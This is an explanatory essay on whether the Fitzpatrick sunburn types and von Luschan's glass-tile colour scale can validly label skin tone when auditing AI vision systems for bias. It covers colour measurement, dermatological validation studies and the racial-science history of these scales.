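# Whether the Fitzpatrick and von Luschan skin-colour scales can validly audit AI vision systems for bias

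## How an audit uses skin-tone labels and what would make them valid

A skin-tone audit tests whether a computer vision system works equally well for people with lighter and darker skin, or depicts them equally often. The auditor has to sort people into groups by skin tone, and many auditors have borrowed a scale from another field to do so. The usual choice is the Fitzpatrick skin type, which has six classes (I to VI) that the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick defined by how readily a person's skin burns and tans in the sun. The older von Luschan scale consists of 36 numbered tiles of opaque glass that anthropologists matched by eye to a person's skin, largely to sort populations by race. Users of both scales had the person in front of them, but an auditor usually has only a photograph. Whether labels made from photographs can show that a system is biased depends on what they measure and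 how well.

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 photographs of faces, and people label half of them "lighter" and half "darker". The auditor runs a face recognition system on all of them. It fails on 10 of the 500 lighter faces (2%) and 40 of the 500 darker ones (8%), a gap of six percentage points. The auditor uses the labels as ground truth to judge the system, and usually doesn't check the labels themselves. If the labellers had put one face in five, at random, into the wrong group, the same failures would give error rates of 3.2% and 6.8%, and the gap would shrink to 3.6 points.

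### Errors and frequencies

A face recognition system makes a false match when it takes two people for one, and a false non-match when it fails to recognise a person it has on file. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies of these errors. In one, African-American subjects had more false matches than white subjects, but skin tone estimated from the images did not account for the false matches. In the other, African-American subjects had more false non-matches, which were associated with low skin reflectance in poorly captured pictures, to a degree that varied by camera. An audit by race and an audit by skin tone can therefore point to different causes.

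Audits of image classifiers compare error rates in the same way, except that a classifier assigns a category rather than an identity. Gender Shades, the 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that brought Fitzpatrick's types into this field, tested systems that guess a person's gender. Other audits test medical software. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (Weir, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports results for three algorithms that classify skin lesions. They scored 0.64, 0.61 and 0.72 out of 1 on skin of types I and II, but 0.55, 0.50 and 0.57 on types V and VI.

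An auditor checks an image generator for bias by counting how often it depicts each group, because there is no correct image to compare its output with. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) took 10,000 faces from each of two generators and called a face dark if its lightness was 60 or less on a scale from 0 to 100. Dark faces made up 33.5% of one generator's output and 34.7% of the other's, against 33.7% of the photographs used to train both. Such a count can show bias only when compared with a reference share. These generators nearly matched their training data, but they might not match the world's population. The same method works on collections of real photographs. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to place faces on the Monk Skin Tone scale, a palette of ten colours by the sociologist Ellis Monk. They used it to show that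 darker tones were under-represented in several widely used face datasets.

### What gives skin its colour

Skin gets most of its colour from melanin, which gives a brown tint, and from haemoglobin in the blood, which adds reds and purplish blues. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018) notes that the density of melanocytes, the cells that make melanin, is much the same across ethnic groups. The groups differ in how much melanin these cells make, what kind they make, and the size and arrangement of the packets that carry it into the surrounding skin.

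A person's skin colour varies across the body and over time. Dermatologists distinguish constitutive colour, the baseline colour of skin that gets little sun, from facultative colour, which sunlight has altered. *Skin Color Analysis of Various Body Parts* reports that, in 53 Korean women, skin measured darkest at the stretched elbow and lightest at the upper arm, thigh and shin. Flushing changes skin colour within minutes, pressure changes it by forcing blood out of the skin, and anaemia and jaundice change it for longer.

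A colorimeter records colour at one spot under its own light. Howard and colleagues placed theirs roughly over the cheekbone on each side of the face. Two white LEDs lit a patch of seven square millimetres, a sensor measured the reflected red, green and blue light, and software converted the reading into standard colour coordinates. They averaged the two sides and calibrated the device twice a day against a white plate. They did not clean the skin first, so a reading could include a tan or make-up, as a photograph would. Other instruments estimate melanin and haemoglobin separately. Haemoglobin absorbs very little red light, so the red reflectance gives an estimate of melanin. Removing melanin's contribution from the green reading then gives an estimate of haemoglobin.

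### Colour as numbers

The standard coordinates are those of CIELAB, a colour system that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The second coordinate, a*, runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the third, b*, from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The commission's aim was that equal numerical steps should look about equally large to the eye, which holds only roughly. It lets researchers express the difference between two colours as a distance, Delta E:

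ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²)

Here ΔL, Δa and Δb are the differences between the two colours in L*, a* and b*. A Delta E of 1 is about the smallest difference a person can notice under controlled viewing. *A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan* (Amano, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reports an average Delta E of 6 between the inner and outer sides of the same forearm in 60 white participants.

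Many studies reduce the three coordinates to one number, the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

ITA is a colour's angle above or below the horizontal on a chart with yellowness (b*) on the horizontal axis and lightness (L*) on the vertical, measured from the point where L* is 50 and b* is 0. Skin with L* 65 and b* 18 has an ITA of arctan(15/18), or about 40 degrees, while skin with L* 35 and b* 15 has an ITA of arctan(−15/15), or −45 degrees. ITA was developed from measurements on 278 white volunteers and does not include redness.

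Researchers usually divide the angle into six classes. The boundaries below come from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | 55° or more |
| Light | 41° to just under 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to just under 41° |
| Tan | 10° to just under 28° |
| Brown | −30° to just under 10° |
| Dark | below −30° |

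The first worked example is intermediate and the second is dark. Raising the lightness of the first by one unit, to 66, would move its angle past 41 degrees and change its class to light. Instruments are not exact enough to rule out errors of that size. Martin and colleagues took four readings from the back of each patient's hand, and the typical standard error of a patient's angle was still 3 degrees.

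Their study shows how an audit can measure skin directly instead of relying on labellers to judge its colour by eye. They tested five fingertip devices, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the finger, on 903 intensive care patients. When a blood sample showed oxygen saturation of 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 1.2 to 26.9% of cases, depending on the model, for patients with lighter skin (an ITA of 46 degrees), and in 7.6 to 62.2% of cases for patients with darker skin (−44 degrees). Auditors who use photographs from the web cannot measure skin this way because they have no access to the people pictured.

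### What a label may stand for

A label such as "Type V" or "darker" on a photograph could refer to any of four things. It could mean how the person's skin reacts to sunlight, which Fitzpatrick's types classify and an auditor learns by asking about burning and tanning. It could mean measured skin colour, taken with a calibrated instrument held against the skin. It could mean apparent skin tone, which is how light or dark the skin looks in that image, given the lighting, camera and exposure. Or it could mean race, a social category whose divisions vary over time and between countries.

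The four are loosely correlated, which makes them easy to confuse. In the measurements Del Bino and colleagues review, skin in Japan and China fell into the light and intermediate ITA classes, while skin in India and Thailand ranged from light to dark. Fitzpatrick's scheme had put all of it under type V, and a form with a box for "Asian" would group it in much the same way. Apparent tone can differ just as much from a person's actual skin tone. Matias and colleagues warn that someone whose skin matches the darkest of Monk's ten colours may look like the third lightest under intense light.

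Researchers disagree about whether an audit should record the skin tone that appears in an image or the skin tone of the person photographed. Thong and colleagues choose apparent tone because a vision model receives only the image. Howard and colleagues want a label that describes the person, and they consider it a defect when two photographs of the same face yield different values. The right choice depends on what the auditor wants to claim. An engineer testing whether a system fails on dark-looking faces needs the tone in the image, while a regulator testing whether it fails dark-skinned people needs a label that stays the same across photographs of a person. If a strong flash lightens a dark-skinned woman's face and labellers put her in the lighter group, the regulator's audit will count the system's result for her towards the wrong group.

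### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They call the thing they are after a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought their methods to the study of biased software, and began with height to show that even an easy measurement rests on decisions. Do shoes count? What about someone who uses a wheelchair? They write each reading as the true value plus an error:

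reading = true value + error

Averaging many skin-tone labels reduces random errors, but not errors that consistently go in one direction for a group. For example, both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more, and averaging more profiles would not remove that difference. Similarly, averaging the labels of ten people reduces their small random errors, but if they all look at the same underexposed photograph, they will all see darker skin than the person has. Dim photographs may also be harder for the system to recognise, so including them in the "darker" group can confuse the effect of poor lighting with that of skin tone.

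Reliability is the degree to which repeated labelling gives the same answer. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on test–retest reliability, which is how stable a measurement is over time when the thing measured has not changed. They mention agreement between raters only in a footnote, because they consider it less pressing for quantitative methods. But people assign most skin-tone labels by eye, so agreement between raters is at least as important here as test–retest reliability. Raters can still agree on a wrong label, as in the example of the ten labellers and the dim photograph.

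Validity is the degree to which a label measures what the audit takes it to measure and supports the auditor's conclusion. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On that view, the Fitzpatrick scale is valid or invalid only for a particular use. For example, it may predict sunburn tolerably well but be a poor way to describe faces in photographs.

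According to Messick, a measure can go wrong by missing part of the construct, as a skin-tone scale does when it has many steps for pale skin and few for dark. It can also go wrong by picking up something outside the construct, as when a labeller's guess about race changes the tone they report. What counts as outside depends on the construct. In Messick's example, reading skill contaminates a test of subject knowledge but is relevant to predicting success at a job that requires reading. Similarly, lighting contaminates a label meant to record measured skin colour but is part of apparent skin tone.

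The validity of a skin-tone scale depends on four things. First, the scale should cover the range of human skin, with enough steps where people differ. Second, its labels should match instrument readings. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with another measure is reassuring only if someone has validated that measure, so agreement with a second panel of labellers looking at the same photographs is weak evidence. Under their framework, labels should also correlate with race only as much as skin colour does. Third, the labels should support the audit's conclusion, so that a gap between groups reflects skin and not cameras, poses or picture quality. Fourth, validity depends on how using the scale affects people, including those it classifies.

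Measurement theorists disagree about whether that last question belongs under validity. Shepard (2016) defends the definition in the American professional standards for testing, which treats the interpretation of a score and its use as one idea. Critics answer that evidence about what a score means cannot settle whether anyone should use it, and that one word should not cover both. Messick held that harm counts against validity when it comes from a faulty measurement. A scale with no class that fits a person's skin would be an example. He considered harm that follows from an accurate description a problem for social policy.

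## Skin type: what Fitzpatrick's sunburn questions measure

Fitzpatrick devised his skin types solely to decide how much ultraviolet light to give a psoriasis patient at the first session of a new treatment. If a scale's validity depends on what it is used for, as Messick argued, Fitzpatrick's should work best for this decision.

### A first dose for psoriasis patients

In the early 1970s Fitzpatrick and his colleagues in Boston were developing a treatment for psoriasis, a chronic disease that causes scaly patches of skin. In this treatment, called PUVA, the patient swallows methoxsalen, a drug that makes skin sensitive to light, and about an hour later stands under lamps that give off long-wave ultraviolet (UVA). Too much UVA burns the patient, so the doctor starts with a low dose and adjusts it at later sessions.

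Doctors at first chose the starting dose by hair and eye colour. But patients who looked alike often could not tolerate the same dose, according to EyeWiki's *The Fitzpatrick Scale*, an encyclopaedia article for eye doctors. *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment* (Sommers, Fargo and colleagues, 2019) describes burn-like reactions in fair-skinned patients whom doctors had classified by hair and eye colour alone.

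Researchers had more exact methods than Fitzpatrick's questions. In *Skin phototypes 2003*, a tribute to Fitzpatrick, Astner and Anderson (2004) recall that researchers had compared three measures with the dose that reddens skin: how much light the skin reflected, how many packets of pigment each cell held, and a visual scale of skin colour. The correlations were excellent, but clinics needed something simpler, so Fitzpatrick asked patients whether they burned and whether they tanned at their first average sun exposure.

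The patient recalls their first unprotected sun exposure of early summer and reports whether their skin was red a day later and whether it had tanned after a week. The doctor uses the two answers to assign a skin type, which determines the starting dose. Fitzpatrick meant an exposure of 45 to 60 minutes to noon sun at latitudes between 20 and 45 degrees north, but others have used different exposures. Ravnbak (2010), in a Copenhagen doctoral thesis on what the types measure, asked about two hours of midday sun in Denmark. *Usefulness of skin phototype as a parameter of phototoxicity* (Chabior, 2009) gives 30 minutes.

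Fitzpatrick himself was uneasy about the method. According to Astner and Anderson, he used to say, "What kind of Mickey Mouse is this?" because he first asked patients how they burned and tanned and then told them how they burned and tanned.

### From four types to six

The wording varies between publications. The table compares Ravnbak's version, which stays close to the original questions, with a later one from Fajuyigbe and Young's *The impact of skin colour on human photobiological responses* (2016).

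| Type | Ravnbak | Fajuyigbe and Young |
|---|---|---|
| I | Always burns, never tans | Very fair white skin; always burns, never tans |
| II | Usually burns, tans less than average | Fair white skin; burns easily, tans minimally |
| III | Sometimes burns mildly, tans about average | Cream white skin; burns mildly, tans gradually |
| IV | Rarely burns, tans more than average | Light brown skin; burns slightly, tans well |
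| V | Brown-skinned persons | Brown skin; rarely burns, tans profusely |
| VI | Black-skinned persons | Dark brown or black skin; rarely or never burns, always tans |

In Ravnbak's version, a doctor assigns types V and VI by looking at the patient, without any question about the sun. Some patient leaflets still work this way. Royal United Hospitals Bath's *Skin Type and Sun Exposure* describes how types I to IV burn and tan, but describes type V only as "Brown skin" and type VI only as "Black skin".

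Fitzpatrick's burning and tanning questions came from work on white patients, and the darker types came afterwards. This order is the same in all the accounts below, though they differ on the steps. According to Sommers and colleagues and EyeWiki, the 1975 scheme had only types I to IV. Sommers and colleagues date types V and VI to a chapter that Fitzpatrick published in 1986, and the title of his 1988 paper, *The Validity and Practicality of Sun-Reactive Skin Types I Through VI*, includes all six. In other accounts, a single type V first covered everyone with brown or black skin, and dermatologists later divided that group into light brown (IV), brown (V) and dark brown or black (VI).

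This history has left type IV with two meanings. In the Bath leaflet it means white skin that tans easily, and in Fajuyigbe and Young's table it means light brown skin. A fair-skinned Dane who rarely burns and an Indian with light brown skin could both be classed as type IV, the Dane from answers to the sunburn questions and the Indian from appearance.

Even for white patients, many possible pairs of answers fit no type. Four answers about burning and four about tanning make 16 pairs, and types I to IV cover four of them. Someone who usually burns in May but is well tanned by July, for example, can be given a type only by ignoring one of the answers. Ravnbak describes a study in which Rampen and colleagues asked 790 fair-skinned people the two questions separately. Only 41% gave a pair of answers that matched a type.

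Some questionnaires avoid the problem by giving points for each answer. *Fitzpatrick skin phototype* (2022), from the Australian radiation safety agency ARPANSA, gives 0 to 4 points each for eye colour, hair colour, skin colour and freckles, and also gives points for reactions to the sun. The score therefore includes hair and eye colour, whose failure had led Fitzpatrick to ask about sunburn.

### How well a type predicts burning

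Dermatologists test Fitzpatrick types against the minimal erythema dose (MED), the smallest dose of ultraviolet that leaves barely visible redness a day later. They shine a lamp on a row of small squares of skin, increasing the dose from square to square, and find the lowest dose that turned the skin pink. They often express the result in standard erythema doses (SED), a fixed unit equal to about ten minutes of noon sun on a clear July day in Denmark.

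Fajuyigbe and Young compiled typical values from earlier studies. Type I skin reddens at 2 to 3 standard erythema doses, type II at 2.5 to 3, type III at 3 to 5, type IV at 4 to 7, and types V and VI both at 6 to 20. The doses rise with type, but the ranges for neighbouring types overlap. In one typical experiment they describe, the average dose needed to redden the forearm was five times as high for type VI as for type I, again with considerable overlap. They conclude that nobody can infer an individual's type from the reddening dose, or the dose from the type.

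These figures also make the answers of people with type IV skin look odd. Fitzpatrick's reference exposure is about 9 SED, more than enough to redden skin with an MED of 4 to 7, yet people with type IV skin report that they rarely burn. Differing definitions of sunburn may partly explain this. Ravnbak points out that a dermatologist counts any redness the next day as sunburn, whereas many patients count only a burn that hurts.

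Ravnbak's own experiments are the most informative here, because the 84 volunteers included Scandinavians, Hispanics, Indians and Pakistanis, Koreans, Chinese and Vietnamese, and ranged from type I to type V. The volunteers stated their type, and Ravnbak then exposed small areas of their skin to artificial sunlight. Type and the dose needed to redden the skin had a rank correlation of 0.79 on the buttocks, which get little sun, and 0.63 on the back (1 would mean that the two put everyone in the same order). Without the type V volunteers, the correlations fell to 0.58 and 0.42. Much of the scale's success therefore came from separating brown-skinned people from everyone else, which could have been done just as well by looking at them. Readings from a meter that estimates pigment from reflected light correlated more strongly with the dose at both sites, at 0.87 and 0.81, and these correlations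 fell less without the type V volunteers.

Ravnbak also ran the analysis in reverse and tried to predict each volunteer's stated type from the measurements. After a single exposure, only the amount of pigment in the skin beforehand helped, and the dose that reddened the skin added nothing. One of these single-exposure models correctly placed 17 of the 19 type V volunteers but none of the 12 type II volunteers. After several exposures, the doses needed to redden and to tan the skin did help. Ravnbak infers that when people are asked how they burn and tan, they answer largely from how dark they are.

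That gives some support to using the types as colour labels, but it also means that the questions are a poor measure of what they ask about.

Results for other groups are mostly weaker. In a Thai sample of types III to V that Ravnbak cites, the reddening dose correlated only weakly with pigment, at 0.36 for unexposed skin and 0.39 for exposed skin, so even a perfect colour label would have been a poor predictor of burning in that sample. Sommers and colleagues cite a population sample of 2,656 people in which Fitzpatrick type correlated with sun sensitivity at 0.35 among white participants, 0.27 among Mexican Hispanic participants and 0.09 among Black participants. For Arab skin, the only figure Ravnbak gives is for Kuwaitis, whose pigment raises the reddening dose to about 2.5 times that of an average light-skinned white person, compared with 10 to 15 times for very dark black skin. These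 figures don't show whether a Kuwaiti's stated type would predict how that person burns.

Memory adds further error. When researchers asked the same people again some months later, only two in three got the same type. The answer "tan about average" also depends on whom people compare themselves with. In a Danish sample, 41% put themselves in type III or IV, presumably because they were comparing themselves with other Danes, who are among the palest people in the world.

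### "Burn" and "tan" on dark skin

Redness is hard to see through melanin. Fajuyigbe and Young describe a demonstration in which Diffey and Robson exposed white skin to ultraviolet and then laid dark plastic filters over it. With the filters in place, the lowest dose at which an observer reported redness at least doubled, although the skin itself had not changed.

Dark skin therefore appears more resistant to sunburn than it is, because observers miss some of the burning. A laser technique that measures blood flow in the skin gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Type VI needed an average of 8.7 times the dose of type I when researchers judged burning by eye, but 6.3 times when they looked for a 30% rise in blood flow. With the laser, results for type VI also varied much less from person to person. This weakens the evidence against the scale as well as the evidence for it, since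 a low correlation between type and reddening dose in Black participants may partly reflect errors in measuring the dose.

Patients, like observers, have difficulty recognising sunburn on skin that doesn't visibly redden. They may feel heat or soreness after a day in the sun and still not call it a burn. Sommers and colleagues describe a study of 270 people of several ethnic groups in which 42% gave answers about colour, burning and tanning that did not fit any Fitzpatrick type. Some Black participants said they did not tan, but their skin got darker. When researchers offered Fitzpatrick's types to a sample of 2,085 African Americans in California, 59% chose "none of the above describes me".

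These people can still react to the sun. In a South African study that Sommers and colleagues also cite, 95.6% of 390 Black participants described themselves as photosensitive. The study's researchers suggested keeping type VI for people of any colour who have no sensitivity to the sun, which would have excluded almost all of their Black participants.

### Skin type as a word for race

Before the mid-1960s, dermatologists routinely classified skin colour with racial terms such as "Caucasoid" and "Mongoloid". Astner and Anderson credit Fitzpatrick with ending this, because doctors could now ask patients how their skin reacted to sun instead of inferring it from their ancestry. But once types V and VI meant brown and black skin, a doctor could again assign a type without asking the patient anything.

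Doctors do use Fitzpatrick type as a word for skin colour. *Comment on "Racial Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type"* (2020), a dermatologist's reply to an article by Ware and colleagues in the journal *Cutis*, describes how many trainees presenting cases at hospital meetings mention the patient's appearance, including skin colour, before the rash. Colleagues in the writer's department disagreed about whether Fitzpatrick type was a proper way to describe that colour. Some reference works also link type to ancestry. FPnotebook's *Fitzpatrick Skin Type*, a quick guide for clinicians, describes type IV as brown skin, "mediterranean or caucasian", and the Bath leaflet calls it the "Mediterranean Type". Neither source shows how often doctors choose a type by race alone.

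Race predicts skin type fairly well for some groups and poorly for others. Sommers and colleagues asked 446 women in Philadelphia and San Juan, Puerto Rico, to choose among six descriptions. Of the Black women, 71% chose type VI, but 14% chose II or III. They also cite a sample of 350 people, nearly all Mexican American, whose answers ranged from type I to type V, with 42% choosing type II. He, McCulloch and Boscardin (2014) reached much the same conclusion in their study of 3,386 people, titled *Self-reported pigmentary phenotypes and race are significant but incomplete predictors*.

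Sommers and colleagues read out the description of type VI as "dark brown or black, never burns". For a woman with very dark skin who has burned, the colour is right but "never burns" is wrong. If she chooses type VI for its colour, the researcher records that she never burns.

### The case for the scale in the clinic

Dermatologists still use the types to set phototherapy doses, and they have reasons to. Sommers and colleagues report that in multi-centre psoriasis studies where doctors based the dose on type, only 2 to 3% of patients failed to improve or had to stop treatment. According to an EyeWiki article updated in May 2026, phototherapy protocols commonly let a doctor set the first dose by either type or a measured minimal erythema dose (MED), then adjust it to the patient's response.

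Because the doctor adjusts the dose during treatment, a skin type that is only roughly right can still be useful. If the first dose is cautious, a patient assigned the wrong type may lose a few sessions before the doctor reaches an effective dose. The low failure rate is therefore evidence for the whole procedure more than for the questions. The participants in the early validation studies were also mostly white.

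Ravnbak thinks doctors should not use skin type in place of a test of the patient's skin, and prefers the pigment meter, which takes seconds. Doctors can also test the patient's reaction to the drug and the light together. In *Comparison of Minimal Phototoxic Dose and Skin Type*, Rafal, Hamilton and Gonzalez (1991) randomly assigned 25 psoriasis patients to a first dose based on skin type, or on 25% or 50% of the smallest dose that produced a reaction. Unlike the two questions, these reaction tests take time and equipment.

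The scale also helps somewhat in estimating cancer risk, since people with low skin types get more skin cancer. Ravnbak explains that this is possible, even though the scale predicts individual burning so poorly, because the answers track pigment, which protects against cancer. Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021), in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*, ask whether the same scale gives darker-skinned people a false sense of security. A doctor who takes "never burns" to mean "no risk" may check less carefully for cancer.

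### Same colour, different type

Two women with exactly the same skin colour can have different Fitzpatrick types. If one usually burns in early summer and tans with difficulty, she is type II. If the other rarely burns and tans easily, she is type IV. Ravnbak's measurements suggest that such pairs are common. On a pigment scale from 0 to 100%, the backs of type II volunteers measured 13 to 32%, those of type III 16 to 38%, and those of type IV 22 to 42%, so a reading of 30% fits all three types. Each group had only four to six people, but a larger comparison that Ravnbak cites also found that, on skin that gets no sun, type I had nearly the same pigment as type II, and type III nearly the same as type IV.

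A doctor giving PUVA has good reason to treat the two women differently because, if their answers are accurate, the first could burn at a dose the second would tolerate. Fitzpatrick added the questions to distinguish such patients, so a scale that put both women in one class would not have served its purpose.

Some researchers would put the two women in one class. In a recent trial of a dietary supplement, *Effects of Eight-Week Supplementation Containing Red Orange and Polypodium leucotomos Extracts*, the investigators assigned types from measured colour without using burning history. They counted the very light ITA class as type I, the light class as type II and the intermediate class as type III. They set the lamp for up to 74, 92 or 128 seconds according to type, so the two women would have received the same exposure.

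Someone labelling photographs has a similar problem and no colorimeter. The two women's faces look equally dark in the same light, and neither picture shows how their skin reacted to the sun last May. An auditor testing whether a face recognition system fails more often on darker skin needs both women in the same group, but Fitzpatrick's definition puts them two types apart.

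## Skin colour as a mark of race: from Broca's charts to von Luschan's tiles

An anthropologist using von Luschan's coloured glass tiles would have put both women in the same group, because matching skin to a tile records only its colour, not sunburn. But the anthropologists who matched skin colours by eye usually wanted to learn about race. They began in the 1860s with a printed chart.

### Broca's chart and its copies

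Paul Broca, the anatomist who founded the Société d'anthropologie de Paris, wanted a standard set of colours for recording the skin and hair of people anywhere in the world. Rossi, in *Ten Short Notes on Color, Anthropology, and Makeup*, describes how Broca gathered several hundred samples from people of all races and ages, and borrowed hair from other members of the society when he could not find any himself. An employee of the Gobelins tapestry works who had helped draw up its colour system assisted him with the shades. The chart Broca published in 1865 had 34 numbered skin colours. Some people who saw early versions could find no step between one shade and the next.

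Two travellers using different copies of Broca's chart could write down the same number for skins of different colours. In 1874 a British field guide, *Notes and Queries on Anthropology*, printed its own version with Broca's help, and the anthropologist John Beddoe later compared the two. Shade 24 was pink in the French chart and grey in the British one, many others were lighter, and two were missing. The French originals also discoloured within years. After Broca's death, his assistant, Paul Topinard, tried to re-create a small part of the chart.

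Beddoe used the chart anyway. On a trip round the world in 1885, he held it against people's upper arms, where clothing had kept off the sun. The darkest shade he found was number 42, a deep reddish yellow. He found one match for it among 35 men from New Guinea, two among people from the New Hebrides and three among Australians. He thought these counts fairly represented the order of the three groups, with the Australians darkest, but one or two more matches in New Guinea could have changed that order.

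Many of Beddoe's British colleagues doubted that colour had anything to do with race. His mentor, Henry Rawlinson, pointed out that Herodotus had described dark-skinned, curly-haired people on the eastern shore of the Black Sea, where nineteenth-century Georgians were pale. If a people could change colour so much, colour could not identify it. This argument works only if the Georgians descended from the people Herodotus described. Other anthropologists thought bones and skulls mattered more.

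Beddoe believed that colour showed a people's character as well as its origin. As evidence, he cited the hair of patients in asylums and his impression that seers and prophets were mostly very dark or very fair. In 1905 he regretted that England's "old blond" stock was giving way to a darker city population. Rossi concludes that for Beddoe colour defined race, although Beddoe hedged by calling the peoples he had ranked "races, if I may call them so". The numbers from his charts could not support his claims about character, because he had only anecdotes to compare them with.

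In 1887 Francis Galton, the statistician who founded eugenics, proposed a chart that would not fade. In Rome he had noticed how well ancient mosaics kept their colour, and had visited the Vatican workshop that supplied material for new ones. The workshop had 10,752 classified colours, of which 500 matched the "flesh tints appropriate to European nations". Galton suggested to the Anthropological Institute in London that museums keep small slabs set with six of these colours, labelled A to F, from which painters could make copies for travellers. He said that the point of measuring people was "to define the individual and the race", but six colours were too few to do much of either. Neither the London institute nor the Paris society ever produced a permanent standard.

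### Thirty-six pieces of glass

Felix von Luschan, an Austrian-born anthropologist at Berlin's ethnography museum, produced a skin-colour scale of 36 numbered rectangles of opaque glass, which the museum sold. According to *Articulating race* (Beatty and Hristova, 2018), he wanted to replace ambiguous verbal descriptions of skin. Two travellers might describe the same skin as "light brown" and "olive", but with the scale both could record it as "tile 18".

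Sources disagree about when von Luschan made the tiles. *The face as folded object* (Hopman, 2021) and *Colorimetric Scale for Skin of Color* date them to the late 1800s. Harvard's Peabody Museum labels its set "ca. 1900". Rossi and the Jewish Museum Berlin give 1905. The earlier dating may come from von Luschan's 1897 book on the peoples of Germany's colonies. CHISE's *Von Luschan's chromatic scale*, an older copy of the Wikipedia article, lists that book as further reading but does not connect it with the invention of the tiles. The best-supported date is 1905, when, according to Rossi, the set itself was published, though von Luschan may have designed it some years earlier.

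An observer compared the tiles one by one with a patch of skin that got little sun, such as the underside of the arm, and recorded the number of the closest match. This number described the person's constitutive (untanned) colour. The face gets more sun, so even an accurate reading could differ from the skin colour in a photograph of the face taken the same day.

Anthropologists used the tiles on several continents. A Field Museum expedition took a set to Labrador in 1927 and 1928, along with callipers and a device for measuring height and limbs, and reported "a tendency to slightly darker skin in the Indians than in the Eskimos". Others matched the skin of Black Americans, Zuni Indians and people in Iran, Indonesia and Martinique to the tiles. Beatty and Hristova describe how police experts debated whether to add the tiles to the Bertillon system, which identified suspects by body measurements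 and recorded descriptions.

The Italian geographer Renato Biasutti used colour-matching data to map skin colour across the world. Wikipedia's *Von Luschan's chromatic scale* reproduces a map of this kind. According to its caption, Biasutti reportedly filled in areas without data by extrapolating from other areas. *Human Pigmentation*, which also prints a map based on the tiles, says the general regularity of the pattern is clear even in these early studies. Some of the regularity on Biasutti's map may come from the extrapolation.

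### From a tile number to "Nordic blood"

In 1931 Carleton Coon, a physical anthropologist at Harvard, published a study of people in northern Morocco. He sorted tile numbers into three groups and explained each by ancestry. "Light" meant tiles 3, 7, 8 and 9, which he said were normal in Europeans with a considerable share of "Nordic or North European blood". "Medium" covered the usual colours of dark-haired southern Europeans. "Dark" started with the colours of southern Europeans in whom "a slight increment of Negro blood is visible" and included every deeper brown.

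Suppose a Moroccan man's arm matched tile 8. Another anthropologist with the same tiles could check the match, and calling the arm "light" would still describe its colour. But Coon used wording about Europeans to describe the Moroccans he measured. If a reader concluded from his description that the man had northern European ancestors, the tile could not support that conclusion, because people without such ancestors can have light skin too. Much of the skin in the Japanese and Chinese measurements that Del Bino and colleagues review is light.

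His description of the dark group is close to circular. He wrote that African ancestry was visible in these southern Europeans, but unless he meant their hair or features, he was referring to the skin colour he was trying to explain. In Messick's terms, the same tile number could be valid as a measure of colour but not of descent.

### Davenport's spinning top

The American eugenicist Charles Davenport wanted to know how the descendants of Black and white couples inherited skin colour. For the large study he planned in 1910, he had to compare children with their parents. The tiles were too coarse for this, because a child could be slightly darker than its mother and still match the same tile.

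Davenport turned to the Color Top, a toy that the Milton Bradley Company sold to schools to teach children how colours mix. It was a flat wooden disk on a spindle. He fitted it with four overlapping paper disks in black (N), red (R), yellow (Y) and white (W), so that a wedge of each showed. When he spun the top, the wedges blurred into a single colour. He adjusted them until this colour matched the person's skin, then stopped the top and read each disk's share from a hundred marks around the edge. A reading of N55, R40, W5 meant 55% black, 40% red, 5% white and no yellow.

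Davenport reported that in good light he could easily tell that mixture from N53, R42, W5. This is a much finer distinction than the tiles allowed, but it doesn't show that two observers would choose the same mixture for the same arm. According to instructions quoted on the anthropology blog Savage Minds (2011), even a slight loss of speed made matching difficult and the records unreliable.

Rossi argues that N stood for "Negro" as well as for black. The letter is weak evidence because the toy's disks were already labelled, and black needed a letter other than B, which was on the blue disk in the full set. Davenport's method is better evidence, because he compared the share of N in parents and children, and in children and adults, and so treated the amount of black in the mixture as the inheritance he was studying.

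Some anthropologists preferred the top because they found it cheaper, handier and more accurate than the glass tiles, while others found it fiddly and kept to the tiles. In 1930 the anthropologist H. A. Bowman also favoured the top because it "raises no resentment in the subject". The tiles, he wrote, always made people realise that he was matching their colour against a white standard. Bowman was describing other people's feelings, but he had evidently seen enough resentment to count it against the tiles.

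### What von Luschan believed about race

Von Luschan did not think that skin colour defined race. In undated notes he wrote that there was no more a yellow race than a red one. At the Universal Races Congress in London in 1911 he told his audience that the colour of skin and hair came only from the environment, and that fairness was "nothing else but a lack of pigment". The Jewish Museum Berlin gives a further reason for his view: different parts of the same body have different colours, depending on how much sun they get. (This objection has less force against the tiles, because observers compared them with covered skin.)

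He also told American audiences that Black and white people came from the same stock, and that an individual white person could be far inferior to an individual Black person. This gave him a reputation as an outspoken antiracist. In *Outliving the Image*, an essay on his photographic collection, Matiasek adds that von Luschan took a stand against the growing antisemitism of his time. In a 1922 book, von Luschan wrote that dividing people into "artificial groups" by skin colour, skull shape or hair would be completely misleading.

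In the same 1911 speech in which he dismissed skin colour as a mark of race, von Luschan endorsed eugenics and called racial mixing one of the gravest problems facing "civilized nations". He sympathised with American hostility to immigrants from Asia and to "less desirable elements from Eastern Europe". He admitted that anthropologists knew nothing about the moral and intellectual qualities of people of mixed descent and called for research, but still declared that "natural law will never allow racial barriers to fall".

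His career also depended on Germany's colonies. Matiasek describes how he lobbied colonial circles for objects and photographs and presented his science as indispensable to successful colonial policy.

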